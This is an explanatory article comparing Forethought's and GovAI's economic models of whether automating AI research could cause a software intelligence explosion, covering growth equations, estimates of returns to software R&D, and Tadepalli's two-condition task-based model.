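# Could automating AI research cause a software intelligence explosion? The analyses by Forethought and GovAI

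## What is a software intelligence explosion, and what have Forethought and GovAI published about it?

A software intelligence explosion (SIE) is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress driven by better software alone, with a fixed stock of computer chips. In the proposed loop, AI systems take over the research and engineering that produces new AI systems. The new systems do that work better or more cheaply, so their successors arrive sooner. It is an open question whether this loop would speed up or slow down as the easy improvements run out.

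Two research organisations have tried to answer this question with economic models and data on recent AI progress. Forethought is a small nonprofit that studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, began in 2018 at the University of Oxford and is now an independent nonprofit that researches how the world might manage advanced AI.

### From Good's argument to fixed chips

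The underlying argument comes from mathematician I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined a machine that surpasses the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so this machine could design better machines than people can. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

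The philosopher Toby Ord observes that Good left one step implicit. The process has to repeat, with each system creating another that is better at AI research than itself (Ord, 2026). The rest of Ord's paper, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is about the mathematics of that repetition. Good's premises also leave open how large each improvement is and how long it takes. If every generation gained half as much as the one before, the gains would add up to a finite total and there would be no explosion. Most of the recent work is about the size and timing of these improvements.

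The recent work also assumes a less capable machine than Good's. Forethought's main paper, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), considers "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation" (ASARA), which could replace any remote research worker at the companies that advance the state of the art. Such systems need not be able to run a factory or a hospital. Eth and Davidson note that sceptics of an intelligence explosion have usually questioned whether AI could build better chips fast enough to sustain it. The software version avoids that objection by assuming no new chips. Davidson discussed the same scenario in 2023, calling it a "software-only singularity".

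"Software" has a wide meaning here. It covers nearly everything in AI development other than raw computing power:

- the architecture of a model, the algorithm that trains it, and the selection or artificial generation of its training data;
- improvements after the main training run, such as fine-tuning, better prompts, and "scaffolding", meaning programs around a model that let it use tools or work in several steps;
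- ways of using computing power at run time, as in reasoning models that give better answers when they think for longer.

Gains from these sources can be large even when hardware doesn't change. Eth and Davidson cite an OpenAI analysis of image recognition, which found that the computing power needed to train a system to a set level of performance fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Some software progress is like this and achieves an existing ability with less computing power, while some produces abilities that earlier systems lacked. The two are hard to separate, because a developer that learns to train models with less computing power can use what it saves to train a larger, more capable model.

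Eth and Davidson assume a fixed stock of chips for the sake of analysis. They expect that companies would actually keep adding hardware, which would make an intelligence explosion more likely than their argument implies. At GovAI, Tadepalli (2026) makes the same assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, but on the grounds that an SIE would happen so quickly that new chips would probably play no part in the loop.

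In an SIE, progress keeps getting faster after AI takes over a large share of AI research. An initial burst is not enough, because the sudden addition of labour should speed up progress whether or not the acceleration continues. Tadepalli's formal definition holds computing hardware and the number of human researchers fixed, and requires the growth rate of AI technology to keep rising, at a sustained proportional rate, as the technology advances. This excludes a temporary rise in the growth rate and a rise that levels off, however high the final rate.

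### Why software would move faster than chips

Improving software is one of three ways AI could speed up its own development. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes them by the kind of work AI takes over and gives rough odds for each.

| Feedback loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay in each round | Chance that the loop alone sustains acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
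| Software | Research and engineering at AI developers | Training a new model: about 3 months | About 50% |
| Chip technology | Research and design at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Fitting new technology into factories and printing a stock of new chips: many months | About 65% |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, from mining to assembly, with robots | Building new factories: years | About 80% |

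The odds ignore human obstacles such as regulation or conflict, and Forethought calls them very rough.

Software attracts interest mainly because its improvements take effect sooner than hardware improvements. A developer that trains a new model every three months can complete the software loop four times a year, and fine-tuning and similar improvements take even less time. A better chip design has no effect until a factory has adopted it and produced chips in quantity. So even if AI became capable of chip research as early as software research, software could account for most of the early progress.

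AI would probably learn one before the other, though. AI companies can observe their own work directly and generate the data they need to automate it. Chip research has more varied tasks, requires physical experiments, and relies more on specialist knowledge that experts at other firms pass on to apprentices. Chip production needs advanced robots, and robotics has progressed relatively slowly. Forethought therefore expects the loops to start in the order shown in the table, with the earlier ones still running when the later ones begin.

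This gives three kinds of explosion. A software explosion needs only the first loop, an "AI-technology" explosion draws on both software and chip technology, and a "full-stack" explosion draws on all three loops. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for the AI-technology version and about 90% for the full-stack version, so it considers the slower kinds more likely to accelerate. Even if software alone can't cause an explosion, one could still come later through hardware, with more warning.

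The three kinds of intelligence explosion would also distribute power differently. A software explosion would most likely begin in the United States and concentrate power in the hands of whoever owned the chips and the algorithms. A chip-technology explosion would also involve countries in the semiconductor supply chain, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion would favour places with a strong industrial base, including China.

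### The equation behind both analyses

Forethought and GovAI share a mathematical starting point, which they take from the economics of technological progress. Ord traces it to work by the economist Charles Jones in 1995. In Tadepalli's notation it reads:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, here AI technology, and dA/dt is how fast it improves. R is research effort. The constant δ sets how much progress a unit of research produces.

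The exponent λ, which is greater than 0 and at most 1, accounts for the efficiency lost when many researchers work at once, because they duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. Economists call this loss the "stepping on toes" effect. At λ = 1 there is no loss, so doubling research effort doubles the speed of progress. At λ = 0.5, doubling the effort raises the speed by only about 41%.

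The exponent β is greater than zero and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the proportional growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = δ R^λ A^(−β)

Every time A doubles, the growth rate from a given amount of research falls by a factor of 2^β. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy, one-time gains that AI developers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

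If the number of human researchers never changes and AI gives them no help, R is constant while A keeps rising, so the growth rate falls. Each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the one before. With β = 1, if the first doubling takes one year, the second takes two, the third four and the fourth eight. Technology still improves without limit in this model, but more slowly than any exponential. Research effort has to keep increasing to hold growth steady. This is roughly what has happened in the wider economy, where, as Eth and Davidson point out, growth stayed about constant over the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially.

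Automation changes R. Ord's version of the step is the simplest. Let the labour that does the research come entirely from AI systems, and let its quantity equal the computing power C available to run them multiplied by their efficiency, which is now what A measures. Putting C × A in place of R gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

C stays constant because the chips are fixed, but A now appears a second time because better software supplies more researchers as well as better technology. The growth rate becomes proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises over time if λ is larger than β and falls if λ is smaller. For example, if β = 0.5, a fixed human workforce would take 41% longer for each doubling than for the last. With automated researchers, each doubling takes about 16% less time than the last if λ = 0.75, but about 19% longer if λ = 0.25, in which case progress slows down despite full automation.

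In the accelerating case, if the first doubling took a year, the ever shorter doublings after it would add up to a little over six years, at which point A would be infinite. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes this literally. Some limit would prevent it, but the equation could still describe a long period of growth before that limit.

Ord also has a reservation about what the model represents. If A is efficiency, the model shows an explosion in the quantity of AI labour at a given level of ability, rather than in intelligence. He treats the result as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also do research that made them more intelligent.

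The two organisations differ on what to include in R. Eth and Davidson use a single ratio between research effort and software improvement, which they justify in an appendix using this family of growth models. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) presents Forethought's fuller model, in which research effort combines thinking by AI systems with computing power for experiments. Tadepalli divides research into many tasks, only some of which AI can do at a given time, and leaves experiments out. The Forethought papers begin once AI has fully automated AI research. In Tadepalli's model, automation is never quite complete, and the outcome depends on how fast the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks.

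### What each organisation has published, and when

The main Forethought and GovAI papers were published nineteen months apart, though by November 2026 people were discussing the two analyses together. Forethought published its account of the three loops on 17 March 2025, and Eth and Davidson's paper followed on 26 March. Eth and Davidson concluded that AI software is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing. In their model, this makes the feedback strong enough to overcome diminishing returns and produce an SIE. They presented this as plausible rather than proven, and named two serious obstacles: limited computing power for experiments, and the months it takes to train each new system.

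On 4 August 2025, Davidson and Houlden published estimates of how big an SIE would be. They thought progress would probably (about 60%) accelerate after the initial boost from automation. They gave similar odds that an SIE would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into that time.

Forethought's next relevant publications came a year later. Ord's paper, dated 28 August 2026, argues that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to achieve than the economic models suggest, because each cycle of the loop takes time. Davidson's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion*, published on 8 September 2026, concludes that a shortage of training data would slow the early stages of an SIE but wouldn't stop it from accelerating.

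In September 2026, GovAI published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, in which Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others urged heads of government to prepare for the possibility. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* followed in October (GovAI's page for it is dated 24 October, the paper itself 27 October). Tadepalli finds an SIE "plausible but uncertain": it occurs in 49% of his simulations. He argues that AI has to improve fast enough in both the share of research tasks it can do and the amount of research it delivers per unit of computing power, and that the second is more likely to fall short. The paper is partly a reply to Eth and Davidson, but Tadepalli thanks Davidson for comments and presented the work at Forethought.

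The most recent item is Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (18 November 2026), in which Davidson and his colleague James Tillman discuss what might stop an SIE. One possibility is that some algorithms help only at large scale, so researchers running small experiments could easily miss them. AI companies hold much of the data that would settle such questions, and Davidson and Tillman discuss the case for making it public.

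## Why does Forethought think automated researchers could outrun diminishing returns?

Forethought argues that an SIE could happen because better software could add research labour faster than improvements get harder to find. Eth and Davidson start with how fast AI software was improving while people still did nearly all the research.

### Software progress before and after full automation

Eth and Davidson measure progress mainly by how long software takes to double in efficiency, that is, to halve the computing power needed for a fixed result. Estimates vary widely between fields. For training image recognition systems, OpenAI estimated 16 months and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated 9. OpenAI's rougher estimates for other tasks were shorter, at 4 to 6 months for translation, 4 months for the board game Go and 25 days for the video game Dota.

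Language models matter most because developers will probably build ASARA on them. Epoch AI estimated that the efficiency of training them doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. An informal analysis found that the price of running a language model of a given quality had halved every 3.6 months since November 2021, though cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins explain part of that. Eth and Davidson choose a figure between these two and assume that efficiency doubles about every six months for both training and running.

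That figure omits some of the progress. Single improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting or fine-tuning, often help as much on particular tasks as a fivefold increase in training compute. New abilities are harder to measure, and Eth and Davidson think they have mattered more than efficiency. They also expect progress to speed up before full automation. Once AI can do 95% of research tasks, for example, human researchers can concentrate on the remaining 5%, which would then get 20 times as much human effort.

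With ASARA, the supply of research labour would jump. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so once training ends, the same chips can run a very large number of copies. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the developer of a leading model could already run hundreds of thousands of copies, and that this number would reach many millions within a few years. The number rises as developers use more computing power for training. The standard way to use 100 times as much is to train a model 10 times larger on 10 times the data. Each copy then needs only 10 times as much computing power to run, so the training chips can run 10 times as many copies.

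The first ASARA systems might be much less productive than these numbers suggest. If a system needed thousands of seconds of thinking to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect efficiency gains to close this gap within months or a few years. They speculate that ASARA's arrival would cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two months.

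### The toy model

Eth and Davidson use a toy model to show what determines whether progress accelerates after a one-time jump in labour. In the model, all AI progress consists of writing papers. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

Suppose the second doubling takes 6 papers and the third takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write 6 papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. The workforce doubles each time but the work triples, so progress slows, which Eth and Davidson call a "fizzle".

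If the second doubling takes only 3 papers and the third 4.5, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1.1 months, each 75% as long as the one before. If this pattern continues forever, the doublings take eight months in total, at which point efficiency in the toy model is infinite.

Improvements get harder to find in both cases. The threshold is a factor of two, because each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce. If the next doubling needs less than twice as much research as the last, progress speeds up.

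### The test: is r above one?

The growth equation behind both organisations' work has the same threshold. With full automation (R = CA), the growth rate varies as A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if r, the returns to software R&D (λ/β), is above one.

In practical terms, r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. This is easiest to see when λ = 1. The original equation is then dA/dt = δ R A^(1−β), and its solution has A^β growing in step with the total research done so far. Doubling that total doubles A^β, which multiplies A by 2^(1/β), so efficiency doubles 1/β times. When λ is below one and research effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency doubles λ/β times. In the toy model, r is about 0.63 for the fizzle and 1.7 for the explosion.

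Each doubling takes 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before. The table shows the result for λ = 1 and a first doubling of 12 months.

| Efficiency relative to the start | Months at r = 2 | Months at r = 1 | Months at r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 4 times | 20 | 24 | 28 |
| 8 times | 26 | 36 | 50 |
| 32 times | 34 | 60 | 119 |
| 1,024 times | 40 | 120 | 642 |

At r = 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, and the number of doublings grows without limit as month 41 or so approaches. At r = 1, every doubling takes the same time. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 1.35 times as long as the last, so a thousandfold gain would take more than fifty years.

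A lower λ brings all these paths closer to steady exponential growth. With λ = 0.5 and r still at 2, each doubling takes 84% as long as the last, and the doublings converge on month 75 instead of month 41. The value of r alone determines whether progress accelerates, but λ also affects how sharply it does.

Eth and Davidson assume a much faster start, with the first doubling taking one month. At r = 3, the next doublings would take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. At r = 0.7, they would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, which would still make software about 30 times better in a little under a year. That roughly matches the yearly gains of leading AI systems in 2025 from software and hardware combined. Progress that eventually fizzles out could therefore be fast for its first year, when AI could already do all AI research.

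### What past research says about r

There is no ASARA to observe, so Eth and Davidson estimate r from human research. If efficiency and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Across algorithms in general, the typical class of algorithm became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. Eth and Davidson advise taking this number with "an especially large grain of salt".

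Most of the better estimates come from researchers at Epoch AI. In *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho covered five kinds of software and warned against simply dividing growth rates, which probably overstates the returns in computer chess by a large margin. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill applied a similar statistical method to newer data, measuring research effort by the number of published papers.

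| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | AI software as a whole | None given | 1–4 | Judgement across several fields, with an allowance for gains in capability |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software once ASARA exists | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision estimate of 1.4, adjusted up and down |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Record of the Stockfish chess engine |
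| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.82–2.42 | Training efficiency against number of researchers |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 | 0.46–3.67 | Amount of training data needed |
| Erdil and colleagues | Solvers for logic problems (SAT) | 3.5 | 1.28–6.90 | Algorithmic efficiency |
| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.25–3.10 | Algorithmic efficiency |
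| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Training efficiency against papers published |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Training efficiency against papers published |

Tadepalli calculated the chess range from the published standard error. The other ranges from Epoch AI's researchers are 90% intervals, and the two Forethought ranges are partly based on judgement.

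Most of the central estimates are above one, but most of the ranges include values on both sides of it. The estimate with the best data, for the chess engine Stockfish, is below one. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that frequent measurements of software progress are rare. Chess engines have strength ratings that show progress over time, whereas most AI software has only an average growth rate over several years. Even for chess, Erdil and colleagues say there is only weak evidence that research effort drove the progress. The link is statistically significant (p = 0.004), but they couldn't correct for other explanations, such as easy progress attracting more effort.

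Eth and Davidson give chess less weight than computer vision because the chess engine's algorithms didn't depend on deep learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI. This is reasonable, but it means their argument relies on fields with poorer data.

The language model estimate is the most relevant, but it is sensitive to how one counts research. A count of language papers leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the "residual connections" that language models rely on, which owe much to computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure based on OpenAI's growth after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and spending on computing power about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of training language models improved about threefold. These figures give an r of about 1.3 if staff is the only input, and about 0.96 if computing power also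 counts, with the two-thirds weight Ho and Whitfill give it.

The definition of research effort alone can therefore determine whether the estimate falls above or below the threshold. The company figures also omit outside research that OpenAI drew on. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise the estimate again.

### Does better efficiency mean better researchers?

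Forethought's range for r is higher than most of the measurements because it includes gains that the measurements leave out. Eth and Davidson think that improvements made after the main training run could as much as double r. They cite an informal estimate by the AI company Anthropic that such improvements were worth a threefold increase in training compute each year, about the same as better training algorithms (2.8-fold). Gains in capability could plausibly double r again. Their best guess for r is about 1 to 4, before accounting for fixed hardware.

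This relies on treating a better AI researcher as equivalent to some number of extra copies of the old one. Eth and Davidson define a capability gain as a "doubling" of software if it increases the AI's total research output as much as running twice as many copies would. Applying this definition to past data requires knowing how many extra copies a given improvement is equivalent to. Davidson and Houlden consider a developer that doubles its training efficiency and uses the gain to train a better model. Small machine learning experiments suggest that this is equivalent to about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden settle on an estimate of 2 doublings.

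Ho and Whitfill doubt that anyone knows the exchange rate between quality and quantity well. An unlimited number of copies of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would arguably have little effect on the world. They don't think this necessarily counts against an SIE, because greater intelligence might be extremely valuable in research, which would raise r. But intelligence may also have grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower r. Tadepalli thinks exchanging quality for quantity is implausible for AI research as a whole, and he builds GovAI's model to avoid most of it.

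Most of the data also concern the cost of training a model, while the number of automated researchers depends on the cost of running one. Some improvements affect the two costs unequally. If a developer matches an old model's performance with a model half the size, running costs halve, but training costs fall to a quarter because the smaller model also needs half the data. Other techniques reduce only running costs. Eth and Davidson expect these differences to roughly cancel out. They did in OpenAI's image recognition data, where efficiency doubled every 15 months for running and every 16 months for training. Those data cover only one field, and Eth and Davidson say the relationship needs more research.

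### Would past returns continue with fixed chips?

All the estimates of r come from periods when researchers had more computing power every year. In an SIE they would not, and Forethought concedes more to this objection than to any other. With the chips fixed, researchers couldn't keep increasing the computing power they use for experiments. They would also lose a source of easy discoveries, because each new scale of hardware made it possible to invent algorithms that work only at that scale and that nobody had yet looked for.

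Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and that automated researchers could learn more from small experiments. They still lower their best guess for r from 1–4 to about 0.5–2, and they call the question open.

Staff numbers also grew during those years, but far more slowly than the supply of automated researchers would. Ho and Whitfill note that economists designed the growth equation for whole economies, where research inputs rise by a few percent a year. In an SIE, those inputs might rise by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation sets no hard limit on how much research can happen at once, so under it a sudden, vast increase in researchers would produce almost instant progress. In reality, some discoveries have to wait for earlier ones, and experiments take time to run. Eth and Davidson expect automated researchers to waste less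 effort on duplicated work than people do, since copies can share databases and coordinate more easily, but this doesn't address those delays.

The definition of r itself assumes that each doubling of cumulative research brings a fixed number of doublings in efficiency. Eth and Davidson support this assumption by noting that, over several decades, the costs of transistors and solar panels fell by a steady proportion with each doubling of cumulative production. But they acknowledge that these patterns concern production more than research, and that an error in the assumption could overturn their analysis.

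### Will r fall as the easy gains run out?

Software running on a fixed set of chips can't improve forever, so r must eventually fall to zero. An SIE requires r to be above one when ASARA arrives, and the acceleration lasts only while r stays above one. Eth and Davidson see no reason why software's limit should be just above the level of the first ASARA systems. They estimate that everything a person learns by adulthood takes the equivalent of about 10^24 computer operations. The largest AI systems in early 2025 took close to 10^26 to train, and ASARA will probably take far more, so there should be plenty of room to train AI more efficiently. An SIE is also more likely if ASARA arrives early, because r will have had less time to fall.

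Davidson and Houlden assume that software is about ten tenfold improvements away from its limit and that r falls evenly to zero over those improvements. Starting from 1.7, r would fall by 0.17 with each tenfold improvement, and by a total of about 0.5 by 2030.

That is the last step in a series of adjustments that shows how Forethought's later estimate depends on judgement:

| Adjustment by Davidson and Houlden | r after the adjustment |
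|---|---|
| Starting point: training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training efficiency also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new scales of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

The adjustment for hardware scale comes from the gap between the two estimates for image recognition. OpenAI estimated a doubling time of 16 months, compared with Epoch AI's 9, using a method that held performance fixed and so partly removed the benefit of ever larger hardware. Davidson and Houlden reduce r in the same proportion.

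The estimate depends heavily on the upward steps. If more capable models brought no extra benefit, the same calculation would give an r of about 0.86 before the final deduction, and progress would slow down. Davidson and Houlden allow for errors of this size by letting r range from a third of their estimate to three times it. About 58% of that distribution is above one, which matches their rough 60% chance that progress would accelerate after the initial boost.

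Eth and Davidson were slightly less confident five months earlier. They gave an SIE a 30% to 60% chance, assuming that chips stay fixed and that people don't deliberately slow the process. They put the numbers in a footnote so that readers wouldn't give them too much weight.

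## Why does GovAI say that two conditions must hold at once?

Tadepalli traces the problem of exchanging quality for quantity to the growth equation. Research effort in the equation is a single quantity, R, so enough poor researchers can always replace an excellent one. In Tadepalli's example, the equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

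A thousand students could write a lot of code, but if none of them could tell which experiments were worth running, adding another thousand wouldn't help much.

The objection is weaker against the starting point of Eth and Davidson's argument, because they assume AI that can already do every part of the job, so each extra copy is a complete researcher. It is stronger when they convert later capability gains into extra copies, and against any use of the equation for the years before full automation, when AI can do only some of the work.

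### Research as a set of tasks

Tadepalli replaces the single quantity with a range of research tasks, adapting a model that economists built to study automation in the wider economy. AI can do a share α of the tasks, and this share is what Tadepalli means by capability. Only humans can do the remaining 1 − α. Two workforces are available:

- L is the number of human researchers, which stays fixed.
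- X is the amount of AI labour, measured in researcher-equivalents. It equals the computing power that runs AI researchers, also fixed, multiplied by their efficiency, ν.

Human and AI labour are interchangeable on a task that AI can do. The tasks, however, are complements, meaning that research needs all of them and extra work on one does little to make up for too little work on another. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the economist Charles Jones (2026) gives the example of computers, which can invert matrices extremely quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

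The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well a surplus of work on one research task can make up for a shortage on another. At σ = 0, research needs its tasks in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs two wheels and one frame, and any surplus is useless. As σ rises towards one, a surplus becomes more useful. Tadepalli uses a central value of 0.61, taken from a model of automation across the whole economy, because nobody has estimated σ for AI research.

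The model assumes that an AI developer divides both workforces among the tasks to get as much research as possible. When AI labour is plentiful, the best division is to put every human on the human-only tasks and leave the rest to AI. The resulting research capacity is:

R = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The term with X represents AI labour, and the term with L represents human labour. Since σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so adding labour of either kind makes its term smaller. The outer exponent is also negative, so a smaller sum gives a larger capacity. The sum therefore depends mostly on whichever kind of labour is scarcer for the tasks it has to do.

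If AI labour became unlimited, its part of the sum would shrink to zero, but the human part would remain. Research capacity would then reach a ceiling:

L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Suppose AI can do half the tasks. Human researchers can then concentrate on the other half, which doubles the human labour on each of those tasks. Only half as many scarce tasks now hold research back, which raises the ceiling on output by about another factor of three when σ = 0.61. Together these effects put the ceiling at 5.9 times what the humans could do alone. When σ = 0, only the concentration of labour matters, so the ceiling is just twice what they could do alone.

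### What 100,000 automated researchers could add

The formula shows how little a very large AI workforce might achieve. The table gives its results for a developer with 1,000 human researchers and AI labour equivalent to 100,000 more, at σ = 0.61.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Research capacity | Gain from doubling AI labour | Ceiling with unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,500 | 3% | 5,900 |
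| 75% | 22,700 | 15% | 35,000 |
| 90% | 68,200 | 52% | 367,000 |
| 99% | 101,000 | 98% | 134 million |

With half the tasks automated, a combined workforce of 101,000 achieves only as much as 5,458 people who could each do every task. Doubling the AI labour raises that figure to 5,614, or by about 3%, while doubling the number of humans would raise it by about 92%. At 90% automation, doubling the AI labour adds 52% and doubling the number of humans adds 23%.

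Automating more tasks stops raising research capacity once AI can do a share X/(L+X) of them, which is about 99.0% here. At that point every task gets the same amount of labour, and research capacity equals the whole workforce, 101,000. If AI then learns to do more tasks, some humans return to tasks that AI can also do, and capacity doesn't change.

### The two conditions

In a feedback loop, neither X nor α stays fixed. Tadepalli makes both depend on the level of AI technology, A:

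ν = cA^η

1 − α = A^(−μ)

Here c is a constant, η sets how quickly efficiency rises as technology advances, and μ sets how quickly the human-only share shrinks. Each doubling of A multiplies efficiency by 2^η and divides the human-only share by 2^μ.

Research capacity drives the growth equation used by both organisations, in which λ allows for duplicated effort and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With the chips and the number of humans fixed, Tadepalli proves that an SIE occurs if and only if two ratios are both above one:

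r_E = λη/β

r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β)

The efficiency returns, r_E, are the number of times AI labour doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If η = 1, so that A is efficiency, r_E is Forethought's r. The capability returns, r_C, are the number of times the ceiling doubles for the same doubling of effort. Dividing by 1 − σ makes the capability condition easier to meet, because the ceiling rises faster than the human-only share shrinks. At σ = 0.61, halving that share raises the ceiling almost sixfold.

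In the long run, research capacity can grow only as fast as the slower of AI labour and the ceiling. The smaller ratio therefore determines whether progress accelerates, however large the other is. The next table shows this for λ = 1, β = 0.5 and σ = 0.61, with illustrative values of η and μ.

| η | μ | r_E | r_C | Long-run change in the growth rate each time A doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.30 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Rises by 7% |
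| 0.6 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 0.8 | Falls by 8% |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.8 | 1.5 | Falls by 7% |

If the smaller ratio equals one, the growth rate settles at a constant. If it is above one, A reaches infinity in finite time, as in the simpler models.

### Why neither kind of progress is enough

Suppose efficiency improves quickly but AI never learns to do more than 90% of the tasks. The developer in the example begins with a research capacity of 68,200. A tenfold rise in efficiency brings it to about 207,000, a second to 315,000, and a third to 354,000. After this thousandfold increase in AI labour, research capacity is only about five times higher and close to its ceiling of 367,000, because it is now limited almost entirely by the tasks that only humans can do.

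This is a version of the Baumol effect, named after the economist William Baumol. When productivity rises quickly in some activities and slowly in others, the slow ones take up a growing share of total costs and eventually determine how fast overall productivity grows. In AI research, the slow activities would be those that still required a person.

Some historical evidence suggests that improving machines achieves little unless they also take on new tasks. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate that American private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, even with machines improving at their actual rate. The estimate is preliminary and depends on a model that already assumes complementary tasks. Jones and Tonetti also relied on ChatGPT's Deep Research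 tool to identify which tasks businesses had automated each year, which they call a "heroic measurement". The result supports the general mechanism, but it can't show how strong that mechanism is in AI research.

Capability without efficiency fails because learning a new task doesn't create more AI labour, so the same computing power has to cover more work. In the example, moving from 50% to 90% automation cuts the AI labour available for each automated task by 44%. Capacity still rises greatly, because the humans can concentrate on a tenth of the tasks instead of half. But the benefit ends at 99% automation, where capacity reaches 101,000. After that, only better efficiency can raise capacity. Without it, the growth equation again describes a fixed research workforce working on ever harder problems.

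Tadepalli therefore compares efficiency gains to population growth: they increase the number of automated researchers when the supply of chips doesn't.

Both conditions concern the long run, and progress could accelerate for some time without both being met. With half the tasks automated, research capacity is already within 8% of its ceiling, so nearly all further growth must come from raising the ceiling. Fast gains in capability could then speed up research even if r_E were below one, but the acceleration would fade once AI labour became the scarce input. An early speed-up in AI research is therefore weak evidence of an SIE under this model, because it could come from capability alone. This is a realistic possibility on Tadepalli's estimates, which put capability returns well above one and efficiency returns only just above it.

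### Why doing a task better counts as efficiency

Tadepalli uses "capability" and "efficiency" in unusual senses. If a new model writes better code than the last one with the same amount of computing power, most people would call it more capable. Eth and Davidson would too, since they count both new tasks and greater competence at old ones as capability gains. Tadepalli counts better code as an efficiency gain because AI could already do the task, and counts only tasks that AI couldn't do before as capability gains.

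Both conditions must hold because the two kinds of gain have different effects in the model. When AI gets better at a task it already does, the effect is like adding labour to that task, but this doesn't help with the tasks that only people can do.

This means that quality and quantity are still interchangeable within each task. An AI system that does a task brilliantly is equivalent to one that does it adequately at a much lower cost, because the developer can run more of the second system. Tadepalli acknowledges that the Radford objection still applies but considers the assumption easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole.

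How much easier depends on the task. For fixing bugs, many adequate attempts may well be as good as one excellent attempt, especially if a test can identify the one that works. For choosing a research direction, many mediocre suggestions might be worth very little. Someone like Radford presumably has the greatest advantage in this second kind of task.

Tadepalli's model also treats all human researchers as identical and equally able to do any task, so enough first-year students could still outperform Radford. But in the model, no amount of AI labour can make up for people on tasks that AI can't do at all. This claim is narrower than the opening example suggests, but it is the one that matters for the two conditions.

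### Superhuman judgement and full automation

The treatment of quality leaves out one route to an intelligence explosion. AI systems might become much better than any person at "research taste", the judgement needed to choose promising questions and experiments. This route is important in AI 2027, a forecast the AI Futures Project published in 2025. Better judgement could make all the other work more valuable by directing it towards better ideas.

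In Tadepalli's model, superhuman judgement only reduces the labour needed for judging. Suppose AI did all the research and choosing directions made up 5% of the tasks. At σ = 0.61, even infinitely good judgement would raise research capacity by only about 14%, because the other 95% of tasks would still need as much labour as before. If better judgement also multiplied the value of the other tasks, the gain could be far larger. Tadepalli acknowledges that leaving out this effect is a limitation, and the model probably underestimates what very capable systems could do as a result.

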